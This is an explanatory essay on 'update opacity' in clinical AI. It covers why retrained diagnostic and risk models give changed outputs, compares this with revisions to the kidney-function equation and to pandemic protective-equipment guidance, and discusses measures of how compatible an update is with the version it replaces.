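# Update opacity in clinical AI: whether to accept a retrained model's changed output

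## Why clinical models are retrained and why their outputs change

Clinical AI models are programs that estimate a patient's risk of some outcome, suggest a diagnosis or mark a finding on a scan. Hospitals and vendors retrain them so that they keep working as patients, equipment and practice change, and a retrained model can give a different answer to the same inputs. In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) describes a doctor who enters a patient's findings into a diagnostic system, receives a diagnosis and acts on it. After the system is updated, the doctor sees a second patient whose symptoms and history match the first patient's in every relevant respect, and the system returns a different diagnosis for the same findings. Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for the doctor's inability to say why the current version's output differs from the previous version's.

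Whether the doctor should accept the second diagnosis depends partly on why it changed. The cause could be anything from better medical evidence to random variation in training.

### From patient data to an alert

A clinical risk model turns inputs such as age, temperature, laboratory values or the pixels of an image into a number between 0 and 1. Logistic regression, the simplest common kind, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products to a constant, and converts the sum s into a risk with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Training means choosing the constant and the weights, called the model's parameters, so that the predicted risks fit the outcomes of past patients as closely as possible. A neural network also turns inputs into a risk, but with far more parameters, arranged in layers. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Miller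 and Blume, 2026) compared a logistic regression with 9 parameters and a neural network with 34,381 at predicting deaths within 30 days of a heart attack.

The hospital or vendor sets a decision threshold, the predicted risk above which the system raises an alert or recommends an action. Suppose a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, gives four patients risks of 40%, 20%, 15% and 5%, and the patients at 40% and 15% later develop sepsis. With a threshold of 18%, the system raises a correct alert for the patient at 40% and a false one for the patient at 20%, and it misses the patient at 15%.

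Two measures describe the quality of such risks, and one can change while the other stays the same. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model gives a patient who has the outcome a higher risk than one who does not. The four patients form four such pairs, and the model ranks three of them correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk have the outcome, though four patients are too few to judge this. If all four risks are halved, the AUROC is still 0.75 because the order has not changed, but the calibration has changed, and only the patient who used to be at 40% still sets off an alert. Two versions with the same AUROC may therefore raise alerts for different patients. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022),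 in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, note that worsening calibration is most likely to matter clinically near the threshold, where a small error changes what happens to the patient.

### Dataset shift

The usual reason for an update is dataset shift, a mismatch between the data a model was built on and the data it now receives, which lowers the model's performance. Engineers and regulators often call this drift. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy et al., 2021) sorts the causes of dataset shift into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour.

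One example of the technological kind comes from breast screening. After a software update to the mammography equipment slightly altered the images, an unchanged AI system began to recall three times as many women. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026) describe the case in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, a review written for an expert group at the UK medicines regulator. A new blood test or a new coding system for diagnoses can cause similar problems.

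The University of Michigan Hospital had to switch off a widely used sepsis alert in April 2020 because its patient population had changed. The pandemic had altered which patients were in the hospital and what a fever was likely to indicate, so the model, made by the records company Epic Systems, was raising spurious alerts. A hospital can also cause such a shift itself by changing which patients it applies a model to. Vanderbilt University Medical Center began applying its suicide-risk model to a much broader group of patients in February 2021. Davis and colleagues, who work there, found that the number of flagged patients staff would have to screen to find one true case rose from a monthly median of 19 to 136. It stayed near 22 among the kind of patients the model had covered before the expansion.

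Finlayson and colleagues use payment rules to illustrate changes in behaviour. After sepsis began to be reimbursed differently from other causes of death, documented sepsis diagnoses rose measurably. A model that relies on diagnostic codes would still treat the sepsis code as it had before, even though the code no longer meant quite the same thing.

In all these cases the model stayed the same. Identical inputs would still have produced identical outputs, but the inputs or their meaning had changed. Rotalinti and colleagues stress that the share of patients above a treatment threshold can change considerably without any change in a model's parameters. A ward that suddenly sees twice as many alerts may be using the same model on different patients. An update, by contrast, changes the rule that the model uses to turn inputs into outputs.

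### Kinds of update

The smallest change is to move the alert threshold, which changes the alerts but not any patient's predicted risk. Recalibration rescales the risks themselves, in the simplest case by adjusting only the constant in the formula. This helps when, for example, surgery has become safer for everyone and the model now overestimates deaths. The risks shift together, so patients stay in the same order from lowest to highest risk.

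Refitting re-estimates the model's weights on new data, sometimes with new inputs added, and can change how the model ranks patients. It is the established practice, but Davis and colleagues doubt it should be the default, because refitting on recent patients alone discards the information in the existing model, can fit noise in a small sample, and may do no better than recalibration.

The most drastic update replaces the model's architecture, meaning its structure. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, replaced an image-reading network of 5.3 million parameters with a related one of 19.5 million. On X-rays, average accuracy stayed almost the same (83.0% before, 82.8% after), but the group of patients whose diagnoses were reliable changed somewhat. A tool built on a general-purpose language model undergoes this kind of replacement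 whenever its vendor moves it to a newer language model, even if the physician's screen looks the same.

An update often needs several of these changes at once. In *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* (2025), researchers ran two versions of a commercial tuberculosis-screening product on the X-rays of 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City. The newer version had a slightly better AUROC, 0.78 against 0.76. Its scores were also much higher, with a median of 0.61 compared with 0.35, so it was less accurate than the older version when the threshold was not adjusted. The Stop TB Partnership, an international alliance against tuberculosis, warns users in a guide that no single threshold gives the same results across versions of the same product.

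### Updating schemes

How often physicians meet a new version depends on the updating scheme. Hatherley distinguishes three schemes, drawing on *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021). Under conventional updating, someone refits the model when a problem comes to light or an opportunity arises, and nobody monitors its performance closely in between. The second version of EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, appeared in 2012, about 13 years after the first, although surgical results had improved quickly in the meantime. Dynamic updating adds continuous monitoring, but the updates are still separate events, made in response to the monitoring results. Under continuous updating, new patient data feed into the model all the time, and its parameters keep changing.

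Tanner and colleagues (2024) tested two procedures for regularly updating a model of five-year survival in cystic fibrosis over ten successive periods, and both guarded against loss of performance. But Jenkins and colleagues list a lack of transparency and "inconsistent outputs from day to day" among the drawbacks of a fully continuous system. They also note that a patient's predicted risk can change while their risk factors stay stable, because the model has changed. In 2022, Davis and colleagues wrote that health care relied mostly on static models with periodic updates. In these models, the changes come all at once with each update.

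### Why the same facts can yield a different output

New data are the most defensible reason for a model's output to change. Suppose a logistic regression for sepsis has a constant of −2 and a weight of 1.2 for fever. A patient with fever and no other warning sign has a sum of −0.8 and a risk of 31%. The hospital then refits the model on months in which a respiratory virus caused most fevers. Fever is now weaker evidence of bacterial sepsis, and its weight falls to 0.4. The same patient now has a sum of −1.6 and a risk of 17%, which no longer triggers an alert if the threshold is 20%. A physician who knew that the virus explained the change would have a reason to accept the lower figure, at least while the virus was circulating. However, more data do not guarantee a better model. Hatherley cites work in which additions to a training set lowered overall accuracy, or accuracy in the worst-served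 group of patients.

A second cause is randomness in training. Training a neural network starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps, each computed on a small batch of patients taken in random order. Many settings of the weights fit the data about equally well, and the starting point and the order determine which of them the training reaches. Miller and Blume isolated this effect by training each model 100 times on the same data and changing only the random seed, the number that fixes those random choices. Average performance barely differed between runs, but individual patients' predicted risks did differ. For the neural networks, the spread was comparable to that from drawing an entirely new training sample. Logistic regression fitted with a standard solver has essentially one best solution for a given dataset, so it largely avoids the problem.

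Lockfisch and colleagues found the same thing in medical images. They trained 50 copies of each network on each of five kinds of image, varying only the random starting weights of the last layer. Of these 1,000 models, all but two were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best copy in their group, yet some patients' diagnoses depended on which copy was used. So when a vendor retrains a neural network from scratch, some of the changed outputs carry no new information, because retraining on exactly the old data would also have changed some outputs.

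A vendor can avoid the fresh random start by fine-tuning, which continues the training from the old version's weights. Fine-tuning introduces a third cause of changed outputs, the loss of earlier learning. The same weights encode how to handle both old and new cases, so adjusting them for new cases can lead the model to make mistakes on cases it used to get right. Engineers call the severe form catastrophic forgetting. In *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*, Ong, Struyven and colleagues (2026) describe a model that outlines the choroid, the layer of blood vessels behind the retina, on eye scans. Its developers had trained it on healthy eyes, and it made gross errors in eyes with macular degeneration, in one scan mistaking a detachment for the choroid. Fine-tuning on diseased eyes corrected that scan almost completely, but the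 group then had to ask how to teach the model diseased anatomy without destroying its ability to read a healthy eye.

### Updating after interventions

When doctors act on a model's predictions, they can bias the data used to train its next version. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) describes how this can happen with a score that predicts emergency hospital admission. Some drug raises the risk of admission, and the first version of the score reflects this. Doctors see the high scores and take patients off the drug, so fewer of those patients are admitted. The vendor then fits a second version to the patients' records from the time of scoring, when they were still on the drug, and to the admissions that followed. In these data the drug looks nearly harmless, so the second version underestimates its risk.

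The first version estimates the risk of the outcome given the patient's inputs. The second estimates the risk given those inputs and given that doctors have already seen the first version's score. The second version's estimate is correct while doctors still see the first version's score, but it becomes wrong as soon as the new score replaces the old one.

Suppose patients on the drug have a 30% risk of admission, which drops to 10% if they stop, and doctors stop it whenever the score exceeds 20%. The first version gives 30%, so doctors stop the drug and 10% of the patients are admitted. The second version, trained on those outcomes, gives 10%, so doctors continue the drug and 30% are admitted. The third version gives 30% again. Liley and colleagues prove a general result for responses smoother than this cutoff. Each version's score is a function h of the previous score, and h slopes downward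 because a higher score prompts more treatment and so fewer bad outcomes. If the slope is −1 or steeper at the score that would reproduce itself, successive versions end up alternating between two values, unless the first score is exactly that score. If doctors' actions and patients' risks both respond gently enough, the swings die out and the score settles at a value that matches patients' risk after doctors have acted on it. That value does not in general lead to the fewest bad outcomes either.

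The proof rests on strong assumptions: each version of the model fits its data perfectly and learns only from the most recent period, and doctors respond to it in the same way every time. A hospital that pools old and new data would presumably see a weaker effect. But the basic feedback loop doesn't depend on these assumptions. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes it in readmission models, where a high-risk flag triggers a follow-up that prevents the readmission. A simulation built on intensive-care data, reported in I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), found that models in use could impair both their own performance and that of other models. Liley and colleagues discuss keeping a group of patients outside the score's influence and refitting the model on their data, but those patients then go without any benefit the score brings.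 For the physician, a lower predicted risk after an update may mean that the danger has receded or that colleagues have been heeding the old alerts.

### Change over time and divergence between sites

Hatherley distinguishes a system's change over time from divergence between copies of it at different sites. A doctor who works at two hospitals could enter the same findings into the same product at both on the same day and get two different diagnoses. This can happen only if the hospitals update their copies separately, on different data or on the same data in a different order. If the vendor sends every customer the same update, the system changes over time but its copies do not diverge.

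Hospitals can have good reasons to let their copies of a model diverge. Davis and colleagues favour local monitoring and maintenance for tools that guide decisions about individual patients, because these tools need risk estimates that are well calibrated for the hospital's own population. They favour central maintenance for models that compare hospitals, because a benchmark has to mean the same thing everywhere. Hospitals often have no choice, since many vendors do not allow customers to recalibrate or retrain a proprietary model under their licences. Small hospitals may also have too few patients to do it well.

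Most of these choices rest on little research. Ong and colleagues argue that medicine, especially academic medicine, lacks a "systematic science of retraining". They say researchers win grants and publications for new models but get little credit for maintaining old ones. Their article is an opinion piece that draws on eye care. Vendors may well know more about their own products, but that knowledge tends to stay inside the companies. The open questions Ong and colleagues list are basic, such as how far performance should fall before a model is retrained, how many new scans retraining needs, and how it affects fairness between groups of patients. Finance and retail firms routinely track successive versions of their models. Ong and colleagues would like medicine to do the same and to add regression testing, in which developers check each new version for errors that the old one did not make.

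## What update opacity is, and whether colleagues and guidelines share it

Hatherley calls an update opaque when experts who inspect the system cannot, in general, explain why the current version gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. Regression testing would show developers which outputs an update had changed, but it would not explain the changes.

In Hatherley's scenario, a doctor enters the same findings for two patients, one before an update and one after, and the system gives different diagnoses. Because the system receives only those findings, the update must account for the difference. The scenario doesn't establish which diagnosis is correct or whether the doctor should accept the second one.

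In practice, a doctor will rarely see the old and new answers side by side, because a model that reads an X-ray or dozens of laboratory values will almost never receive exactly the same input twice. The doctor is more likely to notice something vague, such as more alerts for one kind of patient, or to notice nothing. To observe the change directly, somebody has to run both versions on the same patient's data, which is possible only if the vendor has kept the old version.

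The definition also leaves open who the experts are. A cardiologist is an expert user of a cardiac risk model but may know nothing about how it works, while the engineer who retrained it may know little cardiology. Hatherley writes of "expert humans" in the definition but elsewhere describes update opacity as something that happens to users. The difference doesn't matter when nobody can explain the change, but in some harder cases it determines whether the update counts as opaque.

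### Training opacity and inference opacity

Hatherley compares update opacity with two notions from Anders Søgaard's work on neural networks. Inference opacity means that experts can't say why a model gives a certain output for a certain input. It comes from the model's size, since nobody can keep millions of weights in mind and follow a patient's data through them. Training opacity means that experts can't say how a model's parameters resulted from its training data. It arises because training is sensitive to small details, such as the order in which patients' records arrive.

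A model can have one kind of opacity without the other. For example, a network with two weights is easy to follow from input to output. But if training adjusted those weights thousands of times on random batches of patients, and nobody recorded the order of the batches, nobody can say how the weights got their values.

Hatherley classifies update opacity as a subtype of inference opacity because both concern how a model gets from inputs to an output. But inference opacity concerns a single version, whereas update opacity concerns the relation between versions. This difference gives some reason to doubt the classification, since a change between two versions is not obviously a property of either, just as being taller than somebody is not a kind of being tall. If update opacity is a subtype, every case of it must also be a case of inference opacity, which can be tested.

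### Four hard cases

Suppose a neural network estimates a patient's risk of sepsis at 18%. If the hospital then raises the alert threshold from 15% to 20%, the alert disappears. Anyone who knows the two thresholds can fully explain why, although nobody can explain the 18%. The model's prediction has not changed, but the doctor may see only the alert. This case is compatible with Hatherley's classification, since an inference-opaque model need not have opaque updates. It shows that people can understand a difference between two outputs without understanding either output.

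A change of weights in a readable score causes more trouble. In the logistic regression for sepsis, the weight for fever fell from 1.2 to 0.4, and neither version is inference-opaque. When two scores of this kind use the same inputs, their sums differ by the change in the constant plus, for each input, the change in its weight times the patient's value. For a patient with fever and no other warning sign, the sums differ by 0.8, all of it due to the fever weight.

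Yet the two formulas contain nothing about the respiratory virus that made fever weaker evidence of sepsis. If whoever refitted the score left no record of the reason, a doctor can see exactly what changed but not why. The change may not have a medical reason. When two inputs carry much the same information, as two blood markers of inflammation might, a refit can move weight from one to the other by chance.

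Whether the readable score can be update-opaque depends on what it means to "say why". If it means tracing the arithmetic, the score has no update opacity. If it means giving the reason for the new weight, the score can be update-opaque without being inference-opaque. Update opacity would then not be a subtype of inference opacity, and it would have at least as much in common with training opacity.

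Hatherley's discussion of remedies seems inconsistent. Hatherley claims that post-hoc explanations, which use a second method to give an approximate account of an opaque model's output, cannot reduce update opacity because each describes only the current version. Hatherley also claims that interpretable models, which developers keep simple enough for people to follow, could eliminate it. But a readable formula also describes only its own version. If a doctor can compare two formulas to find what changed, it is hard to see why a doctor could not do the same with two explanations.

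The better reason for doubting post-hoc explanations is that they are inexact. With an exact formula for each version, we can subtract one from the other to find the difference. Approximations may each be off by more than that difference, and two heat maps could highlight the same patch of lung for versions that give opposite diagnoses. An exact understanding of each version is therefore enough to locate the difference between them, but not to say what caused it or whether it is an improvement. The threshold example shows that locating the difference doesn't always require exact understanding.

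Suppose the vendor replaces the model overnight and tells nobody. A doctor who gets an unfamiliar answer the next morning has no reason to suspect the system, and will more naturally look for something unusual about the patient. Under the formal definition, opacity depends on whether experts who inspected both versions could explain the difference, not on whether users were told of the change. A readable score replaced without notice would therefore not count as opaque, although the doctor using it would know no more about the change than a doctor using a neural network. Hatherley's looser wording, about users who cannot understand what an update has done, would cover this doctor.

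Some systems also give varying answers without any update. Tools built on language models often generate text partly at random, so two runs on the same patient's notes can produce different lists of diagnoses. This may baffle a doctor, but it is not update opacity, because both lists come from the same version of the tool.

The definition of update opacity assumes one definite output for each input, but this kind of tool can give different outputs for the same input, both before and after a vendor updates it. If a tool puts pulmonary embolism at the top of its list in 70% of runs on a certain set of notes before an update and in 60% afterwards, a doctor who runs it once before and once after will see embolism gain or lose first place 46% of the time. Two runs of the old version would disagree in the same way 42% of the time. A single changed answer is therefore almost no evidence that the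 update had any effect, and an explanation of the update would have to address how often the tool gives each answer.

### Opacity as a failure of access

Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, revise the notion so that it concerns a particular user in a particular job. On their account, update opacity is a failure of access in which facts about a change that matters do not reach the user in a form they can understand and act on, given their role, authority and available time. The user can "say why" if they can identify the main basis of the discrepancy, tell others about it and act appropriately, even without a full account of the causes.

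Users may lack information about an update because it does not exist, for example if nobody logged the update or kept the old version. The information may also exist but be buried in technical documents, scattered across departments or impossible to find in the minutes before a decision. Even when users have it, it may be too detailed, abstract or technical to use. And a well-informed clinician may still be unable to act on it if the hospital's routines don't allow for getting a second opinion or reporting doubts to someone more senior.

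Ferrario and Hatherley give two examples of useless information. The first is a notice that overnight retraining shifted a deep-learning model's weights. The second is a notice that a revised testing procedure corrected data leakage, a fault in which information reserved for testing gets into training and makes a model look better than it is. The second example is less convincing, because a doctor who learns that the old version came from a faulty procedure has at least some reason to trust its answers less, even without understanding the details.

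The revision also covers more kinds of change. Hatherley had written about versions of a model, but Ferrario and Hatherley include any change to thresholds, data processing, software components, screens or oversight routines that can alter the outputs or what the outputs mean to the user.

Their main example is an invented stroke triage system. It uses brain scans and clinical data to recommend treating the patient on site, transferring them to a specialist centre, or monitoring and reassessing them. After eight months of use, a firmware upgrade changes the CT scanners across the hospital network. The vendor retrains the model on recent cases and adjusts its threshold. The AUROC rises slightly, and the system stays within its approved limits. But it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate stroke scores, and patients near the boundary between treatment and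 transfer switch categories more often.

Four days after the update, a registrar (a doctor in specialist training) keeps a patient under observation who should have gone to the specialist centre, and the patient deteriorates. The registrar did not know that the system's behaviour for elderly patients had changed. The vendor can show that the system met its requirements throughout, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the system arrived, but neither can show that the registrar had usable knowledge of the update. Because the case is hypothetical, it is not evidence of how often this happens, but it shows why an expert's ability to explain a change may not help the person making the decision.

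The revised account changes how several of the hard cases are classified. Moving a threshold counts as an update by itself, and it is opaque to a ward doctor whom nobody has told. One sentence about the change would remove that opacity, even though the network's 18% would still be unexplained. The silently replaced score, which the original definition did not cover, now clearly counts as update opacity. For the sepsis score with the lower fever weight, opacity depends on whether somebody recorded the virus as the reason and told the ward, since a doctor on a night shift would learn little from the weights alone.

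The tool that varies from run to run still falls outside the definition, because the system itself has not changed. But if a vendor increased the randomness, that would be an update.

The revision also removes the awkward classification. Ferrario and Hatherley describe update opacity as a form of "access opacity", a notion they take from Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine, who hold that opacity depends on a system's users and their purposes. The same update can therefore be clear to the engineer and opaque to the registrar, and update opacity can occur even in a model that anyone could read.

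Under the revised notion, a short notice may be enough for a user to count as able to "say why". Ferrario and Hatherley, who propose notifying users when an update changes a system by more than a set amount, imagine a banner warning that transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from before. A registrar who reads it knows that something has changed and for which patients, but still cannot say why the system recommends transferring this 78-year-old today when last week it would have recommended observation. If the system is a neural network, its engineers may be unable to say why either, although they have every weight of both versions. Rewriting the documentation would not fix this, even if one calls it an extreme case of information too detailed to use. The revised notion helps show what communication can achieve, but it makes the original complaint about neural networks easier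 to overlook.

### The double-standard objection

Physicians already encounter changes that nobody has explained to them. A specialist recommends one treatment in spring and another for a similar patient in autumn. Committees frequently revise guidelines for diabetes and cancer, and many doctors who follow them do not know the reasons for each revision. Laboratories replace their tests and formulas. Hatherley considers the objection that worrying about software updates is a double standard when colleagues and guidelines also change without explanation.

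Update opacity can cause trouble wherever it occurs, and how much seems to depend heavily on whether people get reasons. For example, a change in how laboratories estimate kidney function came with published reasons, while many changes to advice on protective equipment during the pandemic came without clear ones.

### The 2021 kidney equation

Laboratories usually estimate how fast a patient's kidneys filter blood rather than measuring it directly. They use an equation based on the patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product. The result is the estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR, in millilitres per minute for a standard body size. A persistent eGFR below 60 is a standard sign of chronic kidney disease.

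The 2009 equation also included race, which raised a Black patient's result by about 16%. In 2021 a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended replacing it with a version refitted without race. Health professionals and the public had been calling for the change, arguing that race is a social category and not a biological one.

Miller, Kaufman and colleagues (2022), in *National Kidney Foundation Laboratory Engagement Working Group Recommendations*, advised laboratories on the switch and listed old and new values for the same blood result. For a Black man of 50 with a creatinine of 1.50 milligrams per decilitre, the estimate fell from 62 to 56, below the threshold of 60. For a non-Black man of 80 with the same creatinine, it rose from 43 to 47, above another threshold, 45, that doctors use to grade kidney disease. Changes in either direction can have serious consequences.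 A lower value may bring earlier care for kidney disease but may also lead a doctor to cut the dose of a chemotherapy drug unnecessarily.

Anyone with the two equations can explain the first man's new value. The old equation multiplied a Black patient's result by 1.159, and removing that factor lowers his 62 to about 53. The refitted constant and weights for age and creatinine then raise it to 56. The reason for the new weights is also public. The researchers decided to remove race as an input and refitted the equation to the same patients' data as in 2009, so the change doesn't reflect new evidence about kidneys.

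According to *Cystatin C*, a review of kidney monitoring in people with diabetes, the 2009 equation is more accurate than the new one for non-Black patients. A physician who assumed that the latest equation was the most accurate would therefore be wrong about a large share of their patients, and would have to check the published research to find out.

Physicians can also check the result by other means. Only 80% to 90% of creatinine-based estimates fall within 30% of the measured rate, so a shift of six points is well within the equation's ordinary error. When an estimate is near a decision point, Miller and colleagues recommend confirming it by testing cystatin C, another substance in the blood, or by measuring the rate directly. The doctor in Hatherley's scenario may have no comparable second test.

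Even this change could mislead a physician who had not heard about it. If a patient's eGFR drops from 62 to 56 between two visits, the physician would naturally conclude that the kidneys have got worse. Miller and colleagues warn of this mistake and of the opposite one, mistaking a higher value for recovery. They want laboratories to inform kidney specialists, family doctors, pharmacists, dietitians and patients, among others, and not to plot new and old values on the same trend line. In April 2026 the National Kidney Foundation of Michigan (2026) issued a template email for laboratories to tell doctors' offices about changes to the eGFR calculation, with a blank for the effective date.

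None of this is update opacity by Hatherley's original definition, because an expert can quickly explain the difference. The revised account better describes the situation of the physician who missed the email, for whom this is plainly a failure of access.

Some earlier changes to the test were harder to notice. After laboratories began standardising their creatinine measurements, researchers re-expressed an older equation in 2006 to match. A 2019 survey by the College of American Pathologists covered 6,200 laboratories. Among those that reported eGFR, 43% used the re-expressed equation, 34% the 2009 one, and 23% an equation unsuited to standardised measurements. A patient who changed laboratories could get a different value from the same blood without any announced change. Results can still differ by region. *Cystatin C* reports that the European federation of laboratory medicine supports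 the 2009 equation without separate values for Black patients. A laboratory that followed this advice would give the man of 50 an eGFR of about 53.

### Changing advice on protective equipment

Hatherley's own example of a badly explained change is the advice on protective equipment for health workers early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Health workers could understand the rules but had difficulty knowing why they changed. One nurse recalled wearing safety glasses one day and being told the next day to wear them only in certain rooms. In *Novice Nurses’ Experiences Caring for Acutely Ill Patients during a Pandemic*, another nurse found it hard to tell whether the requirements followed new evidence or the hospital's low stock of N95 masks.

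A participant in *Health and social care workers experiences of coping* had the impression that the rules changed when supplies were running out. The same participant noticed that staff might need a full respirator mask at one bed but not at the next, which is similar to two hospitals running different copies of a model. In the interviews for *Factors influencing uptake of protective behaviours by healthcare workers in England*, some staff found frequently updated guidance helpful if it was specific and easy to find, but frequent changes also made the guidance harder to follow and weakened staff's confidence that it was based on evidence.

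The nurses' question was sensible. A nurse could drop the extra mask without worry if the authorities had relaxed the rule because new evidence showed that the mask was useless, but if they had relaxed it because masks had run out, the old rule was still safer. Because they didn't know the reason, some staff came to doubt all the guidance, including whatever part was well founded. These recollections from interviews cannot show that better explanations would have preserved trust, since fear and equipment shortages would have strained it anyway.

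### How well Hatherley's replies hold up

Hatherley's most important reply is that people can answer questions, so a doctor who gets new advice from a colleague can ask what changed. Asking was not always enough during the pandemic, when nurses had managers to ask but some still could not tell whether guidance had changed because of new evidence or because of shortages. People also cannot reliably report their own reasoning, so a colleague's answer may be a rationalisation, much as a post-hoc explanation of a model may be.

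But a colleague's answer can be useful even if it poorly describes their actual reasoning. If the colleague points to a high potassium level, the doctor can look it up and judge whether it matters. The kidney equation's arithmetic gives the doctor something just as specific to check. The vendor of a neural network can explain some things, such as why new scanners made retraining necessary, but usually cannot explain why the output changed for a particular patient. So the reply identifies a real problem with opaque models, but it does not separate people from software, because a readable formula provides specific reasons that an evasive manager would not.

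A weaker reply is Hatherley's observation that a human expert affects fewer decisions than a system that may influence millions. That is true of a colleague, but guidelines and laboratory equations are as widespread as any model. In the 2019 survey, 92% of laboratories reported eGFR, and creatinine is part of the most common blood panels. Scale makes a bad change more harmful whether or not anyone can explain it. Scale also has an advantage, since a vendor can test a central update before release, but nobody can test a thousand doctors' changes of mind in advance.

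Hatherley also points to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output instead of looking for information oneself. Doctors may assume that the newest version is the best and stop checking. This seems a fair worry, but it applies to the eGFR too, since a computer calculates that number and few doctors are likely to ask which equation produced it.

The remaining point is sensitivity to small changes. Hatherley argues that a minor update can change a model's outputs dramatically, while a colleague's change of advice often reflects some difference in the circumstances. Evidence on neural networks supports the claim about models: Miller and Blume changed individual patients' predicted risks by changing only the random seed. Hatherley offers no measurements for the claim about colleagues, and concedes that many people have had contradictory advice from the same expert. Sudden jumps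 also happen without AI. A six-point change in the 50-year-old man's estimate counted as a sign of kidney disease because it crossed the threshold of 60.

Changes to the kidney equation are, however, easier to foresee than changes to a neural network. The equation has only a few inputs, so Miller and colleagues could fit the old and new values for a range of typical patients into one table. The changes they list from the 2009 equation to the 2021 equation range from 15% lower to 9% higher. No vendor could draw up such a table for a network that reads CT scans, because there are far too many possible scans. The vendor can only run both versions on a sample of patients and count how often they disagree.

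## How often the same patient gets a different output

Evaluations of an update usually compare the accuracy of the two versions, which does not show how many patients would get a different output. Suppose a system gives yes-or-no answers about 100 patients, and an update raises its correct answers from 80 to 85. The new version might correct six of the old version's errors and make one new error (update A), or correct 15 and make 10 new ones (update B). A fixed case is one that the old version got wrong and the new version gets right. A broken case, which engineers also call a negative flip, is the reverse.

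| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | A: 79, B: 70 | A: 1, B: 10 (broken) | 80 |
| **Old version wrong** | A: 6, B: 15 (fixed) | A: 14, B: 5 | 20 |
| **Total** | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The gain in accuracy is the number of fixed cases minus the number of broken cases, which is five for both updates. The number of changed outputs is the sum of the two, 7 for update A and 25 for update B. From a rise in accuracy from 80 to 85 alone, one can conclude only that between 5 and 35 outputs changed. The number is 35 if the new version fixes all 20 of the old errors and breaks 15 other cases. A system that chooses among several diagnoses can change even more outputs, because it can replace one wrong diagnosis with another.

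### The compatibility score

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) proposed a compatibility score that distinguishes these two updates. Of the cases the old version got right, the score is the share that the new version also gets right. Update A scores 79/80, or 0.99, and update B scores 70/80, or 0.88. A score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors. The name comes from software engineering, where an update is backward compatible if older programs still work with it.

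Bansal and colleagues were concerned about people who had learned when to rely on the old version, so they also defined compatibility for a single user. An update is compatible with a user if it introduces no new errors in the cases where that user trusts the system. Developers rarely know which cases those are, so in practice they have to use the general score.

The score ignores fixed cases. An update that fixed 15 cases and broke none would score 1 and still change 15 outputs, and a physician looking at one of those 15 patients would not know that the change was a correction. The score is also hard to interpret without the new version's accuracy. If the two versions' errors were unrelated, the new version would be right on 85% of the cases the old version got right, the same as its overall accuracy. Update B's 0.88 is only slightly better than that.

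### Thresholds and rankings

The compatibility score requires yes-or-no outputs, so for a risk model it depends on the decision thresholds. The sepsis model that gave four patients risks of 40%, 20%, 15% and 5% classified the first and last correctly at a threshold of 18%. If an update halves every risk and the hospital keeps that threshold, the new version still classifies both correctly and the score is 1. If the hospital instead raises the threshold to 25%, the same new version misses the first patient, whose risk is now 20%, and the score drops to 1/2.

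Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, proposed a measure that needs no threshold. It uses every pair of patients in which one had the outcome and the other did not. Rank-based compatibility is the share of the pairs the old version ranked correctly that the new version also ranks correctly. Halving all the risks does not change the order of the four sepsis patients, so the rank-based compatibility is 1 whatever threshold the hospital uses.

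The AUROC is based on the same pairs, so the AUROCs of two versions limit how low their rank-based compatibility can be. Suppose the old version has an AUROC of 0.80 and the new one 0.85. The new version then ranks 15% of the pairs wrongly. Even if the old version had ranked every one of those pairs correctly, both versions would still be right about 80% − 15% = 65% of the pairs. Dividing by the old version's 80% gives a minimum of 0.81. In general, the lower bound is

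(old AUROC + new AUROC − 1) / old AUROC.

Which measure is more useful depends on how the hospital uses the model. If doctors use it to decide who gets the next intensive-care bed, the order of the patients matters most. If it raises alerts, the threshold matters, because the number of alerts can double even when rank-based compatibility is 1. Ötles and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows what counts as a good value of their measure, or how well it matches what clinicians expect from a model.

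### Retraining experiments on hospital data

Bansal and colleagues tested whether ordinary retraining produces compatible updates, in which the new version is still right about the cases the old version got right. They trained one model on 200 cases and a second on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 runs. For logistic regression predicting deaths in hospital, the AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but the compatibility score was only 0.40, meaning that the new version misclassified 60% of the cases the old version had classified correctly. A neural network did better on the same task, with a compatibility score of 0.76 and a rise in AUROC from 0.71 to 0.84. Compatibility scores for predicting reoffending and loan defaults ranged from 0.53 to 0.72.

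The 0.40 figure is a poor guide to what happens in hospitals, because no sensible vendor would deploy a model trained on 200 patients and then replace it with one trained on 25 times as many. A model trained on so few patients fits a lot of noise, so some of its correct answers are probably luck, and there is no reason for a better model to preserve them.

The thresholds may also have contributed. If the old logistic regression classified 80% of patients correctly, a score of 0.40 means that the new one misclassified at least 48% of all patients, a remarkably high error rate for a model with a higher AUROC. Yet by the formula above, AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.77 imply a rank-based compatibility of at least about 0.66. The two versions' rankings of patients must therefore have been more compatible than their classifications at the thresholds.

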